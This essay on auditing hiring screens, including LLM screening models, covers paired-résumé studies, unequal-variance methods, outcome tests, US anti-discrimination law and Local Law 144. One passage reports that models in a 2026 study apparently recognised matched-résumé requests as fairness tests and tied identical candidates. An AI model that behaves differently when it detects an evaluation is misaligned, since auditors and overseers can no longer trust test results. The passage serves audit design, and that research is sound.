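An auditor who can run the screening model doesn't have to rely on past hiring records, and can instead submit invented applicants and change one detail at a time. With the employer's help, the auditor can also match each score to the person's later performance, or see what happens when the employer passes some applicants the model would have rejected. Several of these tests can distinguish a penalty from an unreliable signal, but mistaken beliefs are harder to rule out.

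### Résumés that differ only in the name

In a paired-résumé study, the two made-up applications differ only in a detail, usually the name, that signals the applicant's group. If one group's applications do better over many pairs, the employer must be responding to that detail.

An auditor can run as many applications as they like through a screening model, whereas it is hard to send enough to any one human employer. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, estimated that 17% of the employers in one experiment that sent out applications discriminated by race. An auditor who sent ten applications to each job and wanted to wrongly accuse fewer than 0.2% of the employers that did not discriminate would catch only 7 to 10% of those that did.

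In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on fourteen large language models. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The table shows five of the models.

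| Model | Released | Gap in favour of White names, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Nine of the thirteen models released since 2024 favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The results for gender were similar. The 2023 model favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women.

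Even the 2023 model gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose only the White candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the gap, but they did not test this and had only one model from 2023.

Other audits show that the result depends heavily on what the auditor varies and measures. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, stated each applicant's race and sex instead of hinting at them with a name. In the hiring part of the experiment, 18 models rated Black applicants 1.14 points higher than White ones on a scale from 0 to 100, and women 0.37 points higher than men. The average rating was almost 95, which left little room to distinguish between applicants. Chupilkin leaves open what causes the differences.

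In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The estimates for the male versions were 1 to 3% higher in every model. But the versions also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman, which a reader could take as information about skills. When the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés the same wording, the man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. When the models recommended jobs, their lists for the male versions leaned only slightly more towards management.

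### When the audit itself moves the results

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether question format matters. They sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking them to rate applicants individually, make yes-or-no decisions, or rank four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

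Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The estimates are too imprecise to show that position matters more than demographics, but an auditor who always listed the A applicant first could easily mistake a position effect for a demographic one.

The models also seemed to recognize the tests. They ranked four candidates equal every time when the profiles were identical or differed only in a hobby. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases, compared with 2% when the candidates' qualifications differed, as they would in a real pool. A tie between identical résumés is therefore weak evidence that the model would treat real applicants equally. An auditor would do better to hide the matched candidates among varied applicants,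 shuffle the order, and use the employer's own instructions to the model.

A careful paired test can show that the model responds to group membership, but not why. A model that marks down a résumé because of a B name may be applying a penalty unrelated to skill, or it may have learned, rightly or wrongly, that B applicants are less skilled on average. Neumark makes the same point about human employers, whose unequal treatment of paired applicants combines the effects of distaste and any assumed difference in skill. Adding more information about skill to the résumés leaves less room for such assumptions but does not remove them.

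A paired test can also miss unequal treatment. If a group-blind screen ignores names and everything else the auditor changes, both résumés in every pair will get the same score. Yet the group-blind screen in the running example passed 13.2% of A applicants and 21.5% of B applicants, because the test it used to score applicants was less reliable for B.

### Unequal variance and Neumark's remedy

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out in 1993 that a paired test can mislead even when the employer has no prejudice and believes the groups are equally skilled on average. The employer may think that qualities missing from the résumé vary more in one group than in the other.

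Suppose an employer accepts applicants whose total skill is at least 1, and the part of skill that résumés don't show has a standard deviation of 0.89 in group A and 0.63 in group B. If the auditor sends weak résumés, which add 0 to the total, only applicants with unusually high unseen skill succeed. They are more common in group A, so 13.2% of A applicants and 5.7% of B applicants would succeed. If the auditor sends strong résumés, which add 2, only applicants with unusually low unseen skill fail. They are also more common in group A, so the success rates would be 86.8% for A and 94.3% for B. The auditor's choice of résumés would therefore determine which group seemed to face discrimination.

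Neumark's remedy is to vary résumé quality within the study. Suppose half of the weak résumés also list a credential that is worth 0.5 to the employer for applicants in either group. The table compares two explanations for B's lower success rate.

| Group and explanation | Without the credential | With the credential |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13.2% | 28.8% |
| B: unseen skill varies less | 5.7% | 21.5% |
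| B: unseen skill varies as much as in A, penalty of 0.414 | 5.7% | 15.3% |

The credential helps B applicants more if their unseen skill varies less, because more of them are then just below the bar. On a bell curve, the credential moves each group's success rate by 0.5 divided by the standard deviation of unseen skill, measured in standard deviations. The shift is 0.56 for A and 0.79 for B in the second row. Dividing one by the other gives

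σ_A / σ_B = 0.79 / 0.56 = 1.41

where σ is the standard deviation of unseen skill. Once the auditor knows this ratio, the two success rates without the credential reveal the penalty, which is zero in the second row and 0.414 in the third.

Neumark's method depends on the credential being worth the same in both groups. This may be false in Phelps's model, because the employer discounts everything on a B résumé if résumés are less reliable for that group. Suppose the credential is worth 0.5 for A but 0.25 for B. It would raise B's success rate from 5.7% to 11.8%, and the auditor would infer a penalty of 1 when there was none. Neumark notes that studies with several credentials can test the assumption, because each credential should give the same ratio. But if the employer discounted every B credential by half, the ratios would still agree, so the test would not detect the problem.

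When the method works, it distinguishes a constant deduction from a difference in variance, but it cannot show whether the deduction comes from distaste or from a belief that B applicants are less skilled on average.

### Reading the weights from the scores

An auditor who can see a model's scores, not just its yes-or-no answers, can measure how much each credential adds for each group. As in the running example, giving less weight to a less reliable test lowers the ratings of B applicants with high test scores and raises those of B applicants with low ones, whereas a penalty lowers every B applicant's rating by the same amount. An auditor can therefore tell the two apart by submitting pairs of weak, average and strong résumés, but not by submitting only strong ones, since both lower the ratings of strong B applicants.

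In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that a European freelance marketplace was using. They wrote 10,800 profiles covering every combination of features such as skills, experience, daily rate and reputation, with names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The model scored each profile against 16 project descriptions, making 172,800 combinations. A weighted sum of the features explained 90% of the variation in the scores.

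The names had very little effect on average, so an audit that reported only the average gap would have found almost nothing. But the model gave some signals of skill more weight for one group than for another, as an employer might if they trusted those signals more for some applicants.

A smaller weight on a test score is justified if the test is less reliable for one group, but the model may instead have learned the wrong relationship between a qualification and job performance in that group. Unequal weights alone don't show which is true, and Hoffmann and colleagues had no performance data with which to check.

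### Giving employers better information

An auditor could improve the employer's information with a better test and see what happens to the gap. The gap should disappear if it was caused only by the test's unequal reliability across groups, but not if it was caused by a penalty against one group.

Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a change of this kind at an American retailer with 1,363 stores. Until June 1999, store managers hired after a short paper application and an interview. Over the next year, every store added a 100-question computerized personality test. Managers saw the score and a red, yellow or green grade, and almost never hired applicants graded red. Because the stores adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare stores that had it with stores that did not yet. Their data covered 33,924 hires.

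Workers hired with the test stayed 10 to 12% longer, a gain of about 23 days for both Black and White workers. The racial mix of new hires did not measurably change, even though Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than White applicants on average.

Autor and Scarborough interpret this by comparing what the test implied about each group with what managers already believed. If the test had given managers a worse impression of Black applicants than interviews did, managers would have hired fewer Black workers, and Black hires would have improved more than White hires. Neither happened, so the test and the interviews seem to have implied the same average difference between the groups.

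The test and the interviews could agree because both are biased. Autor and Scarborough point out that a bias in the interviews has the same effect in their model as a taste-based penalty. If the test was equally biased, or if managers kept deducting the same penalty after seeing the score, introducing the test would hardly change the racial mix of hires. Suppose an employer hires 9% of applicants, about the rate at the retailer they studied, and applies a penalty of 0.2 to group B, which makes up half of the pool. Raising the test's reliability from 0.6 to 0.8 for everyone would increase B's share of hires only from 38.5% to 40.0%.

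Autor and Scarborough therefore simulated six combinations of bias in the test and the interviews. The data fitted only the combination in which neither was biased and White applicants were more productive on average. This conclusion depends heavily on the finding that Black workers hired without the test stayed 45 days less than White workers. If managers had held Black applicants to a higher standard, the Black workers they hired should have stayed longer. But prejudiced managers may also dismiss Black workers sooner, so short tenure does not rule out a higher standard in hiring.

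The study also cannot test Phelps's explanation based on unequal reliability, because its model assumes that interviews and tests are equally accurate for both groups. Autor and Scarborough defend this assumption with earlier evidence that common selection tests predict performance about equally well for minority and other workers.

### Why a shrinking gap is not proof

In their audit of 36,880 applications, Braun and colleagues randomly varied the information given to each employer. Two credentials narrowed the gap between White men and other applicants by about 4 percentage points in routine jobs, but made no difference in jobs that depend more on subjective judgement. The gap in routine jobs was only about 2 points to begin with, so the estimates imply that the credentials closed it completely, though they are too imprecise to rule out a smaller effect.

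Study abroad also brought applicants more callbacks but did not narrow the gap. Braun and colleagues suggest that employers may read it as a sign of family money, which would not make them any surer of an applicant's ability. This explanation fits the idea that gaps shrink when employers learn about applicants' skill, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result.

Even so, Braun and colleagues do not claim to separate taste from information. A prejudiced manager could produce the same pattern. When a job has clear requirements, rejecting an applicant who meets them is hard to justify, so the manager has less freedom to act on a dislike. The credential would then narrow the gap by constraining the manager, even if the manager was never uncertain about the applicant.

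Mistaken beliefs produce a shrinking gap too, because an employer with better evidence about an individual relies less on beliefs about the group. An auditor who saw the gap close would have some evidence against a fixed penalty but could not tell whether the employer's beliefs were accurate. A gap that stays open does not prove a penalty either, since more information can widen a gap caused by false beliefs before closing it.

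The result also depends on whether the auditor measures the gap as a ratio or in percentage points. In the example of Neumark's method, the credential raises B's impact ratio under both explanations, from 0.43 to 0.74 if B's unseen skill varies less and from 0.43 to 0.53 if the employer applies a penalty. In percentage points, the gap barely changes in the first case, from 7.5 to 7.3, but grows to 13.5 in the second. An auditor would need to work out in advance what each explanation predicts for the chosen measure, rather than only check whether the gap shrinks.

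### Matching scores to performance

A manager's impression of an interview usually leaves no record, so Autor and Scarborough had to infer how accurate the retailer's interviews were from test scores, hiring rates and how long people stayed. Their estimates imply a reliability of about 0.39 for the interviews and 0.29 for the personality test, but they had to assume each figure was the same for every group.

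Software can keep every input and score. If the employer also records performance, an auditor can compare how well A and B workers with the same score did. The table shows the results for five versions of the running example, assuming that the employer measures performance perfectly and selects people only on the score.

| How the screen treats group B | Average skill at a score of 1, A and B | Average skill at a score of 2, A and B |
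|---|---|---|
| Less reliable test, and the score allows for it | 1.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Less reliable test, and the score ignores this | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.6 and 0.8 |
| Equally reliable test, penalty of 0.414 | 1.0 and 1.4 | 2.0 and 2.4 |
| Equally reliable test, false belief that B's mean is −2.07 | 1.0 and 1.4 | 2.0 and 2.4 |
| Equally reliable test, false belief that its reliability for B is 0.4 | 1.0 and 2.0 | 2.0 and 4.0 |

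In the first row, people with the same score perform equally well, so the screen applies no penalty. B applicants pass less often only because their scores are bunched closer to the average. The auditor can confirm this by checking the scores of all applicants, since the variance of scores in group B is half that in group A. If skill varies equally in both groups, the test must be half as reliable for B.

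A penalty gives B workers the same advantage in performance at every score. Errors in handling reliability make the difference between the groups grow as scores rise. The auditor therefore needs results at several scores, because at a score of 1 alone, the last row would look like a penalty of 1.

The third and fourth rows are identical, so an auditor cannot use scores and performance to tell a penalty from a false belief about the group's average. The model's inputs and code may help. If the model estimates a mean for each group and moves every applicant's score towards it, the auditor can compare that estimate with the performance data. If someone has added a fixed deduction, the auditor can find it in the settings. A language model has no such setting to inspect, but the auditor can give it increasing evidence of an invented applicant's skill and see whether the deduction shrinks. It should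 shrink if it comes from a belief about the group, but not if it is a fixed penalty.

Comparing people with equal scores also avoids the distortion that selection causes in correlations between scores and performance. Hiring only high scorers doesn't change the average performance at any given score. But this advantage disappears if interviewers choose among the people who passed, because those hired at each score are no longer typical of everyone who had it.

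Few researchers have had access to inputs, scores and performance data at the same time. Bommasani and colleagues lacked performance data, and Benson and colleagues lacked the algorithm's scores. In both cases, another company or department probably held the missing records.

### Passing some applicants at random

Even an auditor with all these records knows nothing about the performance of applicants who were rejected. An employer could fill the gap by hiring a few of them at random. In the running example with a cut-off of 1 and a less reliable test for B, randomly chosen rejected applicants would have an average skill of −0.22 in group A and −0.08 in group B. Combining these with the averages for those who passed gives the average for all applicants:

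A: 0.132 × 1.45 + 0.868 × (−0.22) = 0

B: 0.057 × 1.27 + 0.943 × (−0.08) = 0

The auditor would learn from random hiring that the groups are equally skilled, which the auditor had to assume when testing scores alone. Random hiring would also show how people perform at low scores, where a fixed penalty and an ignored difference in reliability have opposite effects on group B.

Each random hire from group A would be, on average, 1.67 standard deviations less skilled than someone hired in the usual way, and each one from group B would be 1.35 less skilled. Even with 100 random hires from each group, the difference in average skill between the two sets of rejected applicants would have a standard error of 0.13. In some jobs, such as those where mistakes can injure people, an employer could not responsibly hire at random. Interviewing rejected applicants instead would harm the employer much less,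 but the auditor would then learn what interviewers thought of them, not how well they did the job.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, consider a less wasteful approach. They used applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company to compare two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. One, a conventional algorithm, picked the applicants who seemed most likely to be hired if interviewed. The other, an exploring algorithm, gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were uncertain, typically because the firm had interviewed few people like them, and used the interview results to improve its later predictions.

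| Who chooses the interviewees | Share who are Black or Hispanic | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional algorithm, but it still did far better than the recruiters. It also increased the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees when the researchers withheld data on race, ethnicity and gender.

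These hiring rates are estimates, because neither algorithm chose anyone. When an algorithm picked an applicant whom the firm had not interviewed, Li and colleagues inferred the result from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This inference would be misleading if the recruiters had noticed something promising that the data did not record. The firm had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check for this. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters had no useful private information.

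Li and colleagues also looked at marginal applicants, whose chance of an interview depended on which recruiter they got. Those the exploring algorithm rated highly were more likely to be hired, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. The firm was therefore missing good candidates from these groups. Accurate statistical discrimination does not easily explain this, but any of prejudice, false beliefs or careless reading could. Hiring also depended on later interviewers, who may have been prejudiced themselves. The researchers had performance ratings for only a few of the people hired.

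Exploration helps most when a model misjudges group B because it has data on too few B workers. A gap with that cause should shrink as records accumulate. A gap caused by a penalty should remain, and so should one caused by an unreliable test, because hiring more people does not make the test measure each person more accurately. In the meantime, the extra credit lowers the hiring standard for applicants on whom the model has little data. If many of them belong to group B, marginal B hires will tend to perform worse than marginal A hires, and an auditor who ran an outcome test without knowing about the exploration would conclude that the employer favoured group B.

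## Does it matter, in law or for the remedy, which kind it is?

American employment law does not use the economists' categories. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination by race or sex, a rejected applicant can allege *disparate treatment*, meaning that the employer deliberately treated people differently because of their group. The applicant can also allege *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice the employer applies to everyone disproportionately excludes one group without sufficient business reason. Neither claim requires proof that anybody disliked the group.

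### Accuracy is no defence

The Supreme Court considered an accurate generalization in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The city's Department of Water and Power made female employees pay almost 15% more into their pension fund than comparable men, because women live longer on average and so collect pensions for longer. Although nobody disputed the statistics, the Court found a violation of Title VII, because the statute protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man.

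Phelps's employer does something similar by discounting B applicants' test scores. The employer's reason is statistically sound, but who passes still depends on group membership. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bans employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore cannot lawfully make the correction that is rational in Phelps's model, even when the cut-off is low and the correction would help group B.

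The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the Court held that an employer could be liable regardless of intent, and Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) describes the steps in a disparate impact claim. The worker first shows a disparity and links it to a policy. The employer must then show that the policy is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example because it predicts who will perform well. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying another policy that would meet the employer's needs without the same harm.

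The legal boundary therefore depends on whether a screen uses group membership, and it cuts across the economists' categories.

| How the screen treats group B | Economists' category | More natural legal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts a fixed penalty | Taste-based | Disparate treatment |
| Discounts scores because the test is less reliable for B | Statistical | Disparate treatment |
| Discounts scores because of a false belief about B | Mistaken-belief | Disparate treatment |
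| Applies one raw cut-off, though the test is less reliable for B | None fits well | Disparate impact |
| Ignores group but learns from ratings that understate B's work | Taste-based in effect | Disparate impact |

The last two rows could also support a treatment claim if the employer chose the test or the ratings to exclude a group.

The cause of a gap can still help decide an impact case. A test with a reliability of 0.4 for group B predicts performance to some degree, so the employer may well get past the second step. The worker then has to know what is wrong with the existing policy to propose a better one. A more reliable test would be a good alternative in the fourth row but would not help much in the fifth, where the model needs better ratings.

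### What the rules make auditors calculate

The 0.8 threshold for adverse impact, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. Bommasani and colleagues also require the gap to be statistically significant, with a z-statistic of at least 1.96. The running example has an impact ratio of 0.43, but its z-statistic would be only 1.8 with 100 applicants from each group, compared with 2.6 with 200 from each.

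New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent audit each year and publish impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It sets no minimum ratio. When a tool produces scores, the city's rules define a group's rate as the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample.

In the running example, half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio would be 1.0, even if the employer passed only applicants scoring above 1 and the ratio of pass rates was 0.43. Suppose instead that the test was equally reliable for both groups and the employer subtracted 0.414 from B applicants' scores. With equal numbers from each group, about 59% of A applicants and 41% of B applicants would score above the median, a ratio of 0.69. The published ratios would differ even though each group's pass rate at the employer's cut-off was the same in both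 cases. But a ratio of 0.69 would not prove that the employer had penalized B applicants, because lower average skill in group B would produce the same figure.

The four-fifths rule and Local Law 144 both use only selection data, and auditors cannot tell from pass rates which kind of discrimination produced them. However, the 1978 guidelines include a passage on test fairness that requires performance data and covers groups that score lower on a test without doing correspondingly worse in the job.

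*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites a study by Wright and colleagues of 391 New York employers, 5% of which had posted an audit. Of those audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most tools pass, or that employers with poor results don't publish them, since employers have discretion to decide whether the law covers them.

### Federal enforcement in 2026

Federal agencies have largely given up disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give such claims low priority. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory.

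On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) argues that an employer need only show that a practice "rationally serves a valid business purpose". The office treats aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores as presumptively job-related. Workers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less disparity. On this reading, the unreliable test in the running example would almost certainly survive the second step, and the case would depend on whether workers could prove that such an alternative exists.

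*The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes the department as objecting to liability based on impact alone, without enough regard to the employer's intent. If regulators treat a gap mainly as evidence of intent, it matters more whether a penalty or an unreliable test caused it, and the selection data that employers now collect cannot show which did.

The opinion does not bind the courts, as the law firm Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains. It also does not end private lawsuits or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

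The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, which tell employers how to show that a test with an adverse impact is job-related. The National Law Review reports that the government's regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Other agencies could still apply the guidelines, and employers must still keep the demographic records needed to evaluate adverse impact (DirectEmployers, 2026). But in July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the workforce reports that large employers file, which would leave outsiders with less data.

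### Mobley v. Workday, the states and Europe

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). The case continues, and the court has given preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim for age discrimination (Barach, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, 2026). Because that claim alleges disparate impact, the applicants do not have to prove that anyone at Workday intended to discriminate.

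In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The lawsuit includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. The ruling allows the case to proceed but does not decide whether the software discriminated. An audit under New York City's Local Law 144 would help little with the age and disability claims, because the city does not require impact ratios for either.

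Some states have their own rules. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Those records could help an auditor more than a published ratio, particularly if they include scores.

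The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk and requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring after a system goes into use. Galdón-Clavell notes that a May 2026 agreement postponed the deadline for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. European law also prohibits indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, but sets no numerical threshold like 0.8.

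### What an overall ratio can hide

Selection data can hide even the gap itself when positions are pooled, as they were in the pymetrics ratios. Bommasani and colleagues found that 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more applications would have received a recommendation. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 29,320. Grouping positions by occupation still hid almost all of the adverse impact.

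The researchers probably undercounted these gaps, because they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They found the gaps even though pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each model and the games don't overtly reveal anyone's race.

The running example shows how pooling can hide a gap. Suppose an employer uses a cut-off of 1 for a selective job and −1 for an unselective one, and each job attracts equal numbers from both groups.

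| Treatment of group B | Selective job, A and B | Unselective job, A and B | Pooled, A and B | Pooled impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable test, no penalty | 13.2% and 5.7% | 86.8% and 94.3% | 50.0% and 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Equally reliable test, penalty of 0.414 | 13.2% and 5.7% | 86.8% and 74.4% | 50.0% and 40.0% | 0.80 |

The effects of unequal reliability in the two jobs cancel out, so they don't show in the pooled figures. The penalty still shows, but the employer barely meets the four-fifths standard. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring impact separately for each position, and point out that New York's guidance does not address the difference.

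Galdón-Clavell found a similar problem at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service. The service's analysts search the commercial platform TalentClue for candidates, review the results and send a shortlist to the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting was less even between women and men for particular kinds of job.

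| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

The gap was not significant in jobs paying less than €15,000. The overall gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, so an audit's findings would have depended on its date.

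Galdón-Clavell argues that the kind of audit New York requires would have missed these disparities. The comparison is loose, because a New York audit covers a tool's output, not final hires, and in Barcelona people drew up the shortlists. But the software's part in those shortlists could not be measured, because nobody recorded which candidates a search had left out.

The Barcelona data also cannot show why women fared worse, because they contain nothing about candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, or about how hires performed. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the service did not record whether they did. Unlike an impact ratio, a search log could have shown directly whether analysts excluded candidates by sex.

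### Choosing a remedy

An employer who wants to close a gap has to know its cause. The next table assumes a cut-off of 1 and compares a remedy aimed at the cause with a perfect test of skill. In every row, 13.2% of A applicants pass at first, and 15.9% would pass with the perfect test.

| Why only 5.7% of B applicants pass | Targeted remedy | B's pass rate after that remedy | B's pass rate with a perfect test instead |
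|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.414 | Remove it | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Ratings that understate B's work by 0.414 | Correct them and retrain the model | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| False belief that B's mean skill is −2.07 | Correct the belief | 13.2% | 15.9% |
| Test half as reliable for B | Make it as reliable as for A | 13.2% | 15.9% |

Buying a better test would leave most of the gap in place if the gap came from prejudice, and training managers to set aside their prejudices would not make an unreliable test more accurate.

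Hiding group membership is legally safer than adjusting scores by group, and it would stop a model from penalizing a group directly. But other inputs may still reveal the group, and if the test is less reliable for B, hiding membership can raise or lower B's pass rate, as the group-blind screen showed. Barach tested a method that resets known proxies for group membership and scores each person again. In census income data and criminal-justice records, correcting the affected decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but not to legal parity, because ordinary qualifications were also correlated with group membership. Neither dataset came from hiring, where the effect might be larger or smaller.

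The kind of discrimination also affects whether a gap is likely to close without intervention. In Becker's theory, an employer who turns away good B workers out of prejudice leaves them to less prejudiced competitors, who should do better. Competition protects B workers less when the prejudice comes from customers. Making the best use of an unreliable test also doesn't put an employer at a competitive disadvantage, though anyone who finds a better test gains an advantage.

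Shared software could weaken these pressures, because if one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, the next may make the same error. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company. Of the applicants who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, the number of applicants whom every employer rejected was about what independent decisions would produce.

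Some of the repeated rejections may have been correct, since a weak applicant is likely to fail more than one good test. But when the researchers had 495 models score a random sample of 939 applicants, at least 52 models recommended each one. The applicants with no recommendations were therefore probably suited to at least one job, although the sample doesn't measure how well any of them would have performed.

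### Harm already in the signals

J. Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas argue in *Systemic Discrimination: Theory and Measurement* that economists have focused too narrowly on how decision-makers respond to group membership. They define *direct discrimination* as treating people with the same record differently because of their group. In *systemic discrimination*, equally qualified people have different records, often because someone treated them unequally earlier. Together these make up *total discrimination*, the difference in treatment between equally qualified members of two groups.

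Suppose a screen with a reliability of 0.8 for both groups relies on references from past employers, who understate every B applicant's ability by 0.52. The screen has no data on anyone's group and passes everyone whose reference is above 1.25. Again, 13.2% of A applicants and 5.7% of B applicants pass. Nobody at the hiring firm is prejudiced, and the screen treats applicants with equal references equally. All of the discrimination is systemic, and an audit that compared only applicants with equal references would find none.

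Phelps's employer shows that the two parts can also work in opposite directions. If the employer treated B applicants' noisier scores like A applicants' scores, 21.5% of B applicants would pass. The total gap therefore divides as follows, in percentage points:

systemic + direct = (13.2 − 21.5) + (21.5 − 5.7) = −8.3 + 15.8 = 7.5

The noise in group B's scores would by itself favour the group, but the employer's discount more than offsets that advantage. These figures are for a high cut-off, and both effects would reverse at a low one.

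*Griggs* fits this wider view. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs, in a state whose segregated schools had given Black people an inferior education. The company had not shown that either requirement measured ability to do those jobs. Asking whether its managers disliked Black applicants or were estimating their skill would have missed much of the harm.

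Measuring total discrimination is difficult, however, because the auditor needs to know how qualified every applicant is, including those the employer rejected. The result also depends on what counts as a qualification. If poor schools have left B applicants less skilled, comparing equally skilled applicants leaves out the harm the schools did. Comparing people with equal childhood potential would include that harm, but few employers could measure such potential or repair the harm through hiring.

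A measure of the total also does not show an employer what to change. In the example with the references, telling recruiters to treat equal references equally would accomplish nothing, because they already do. The employer would have to correct the references or stop using them.
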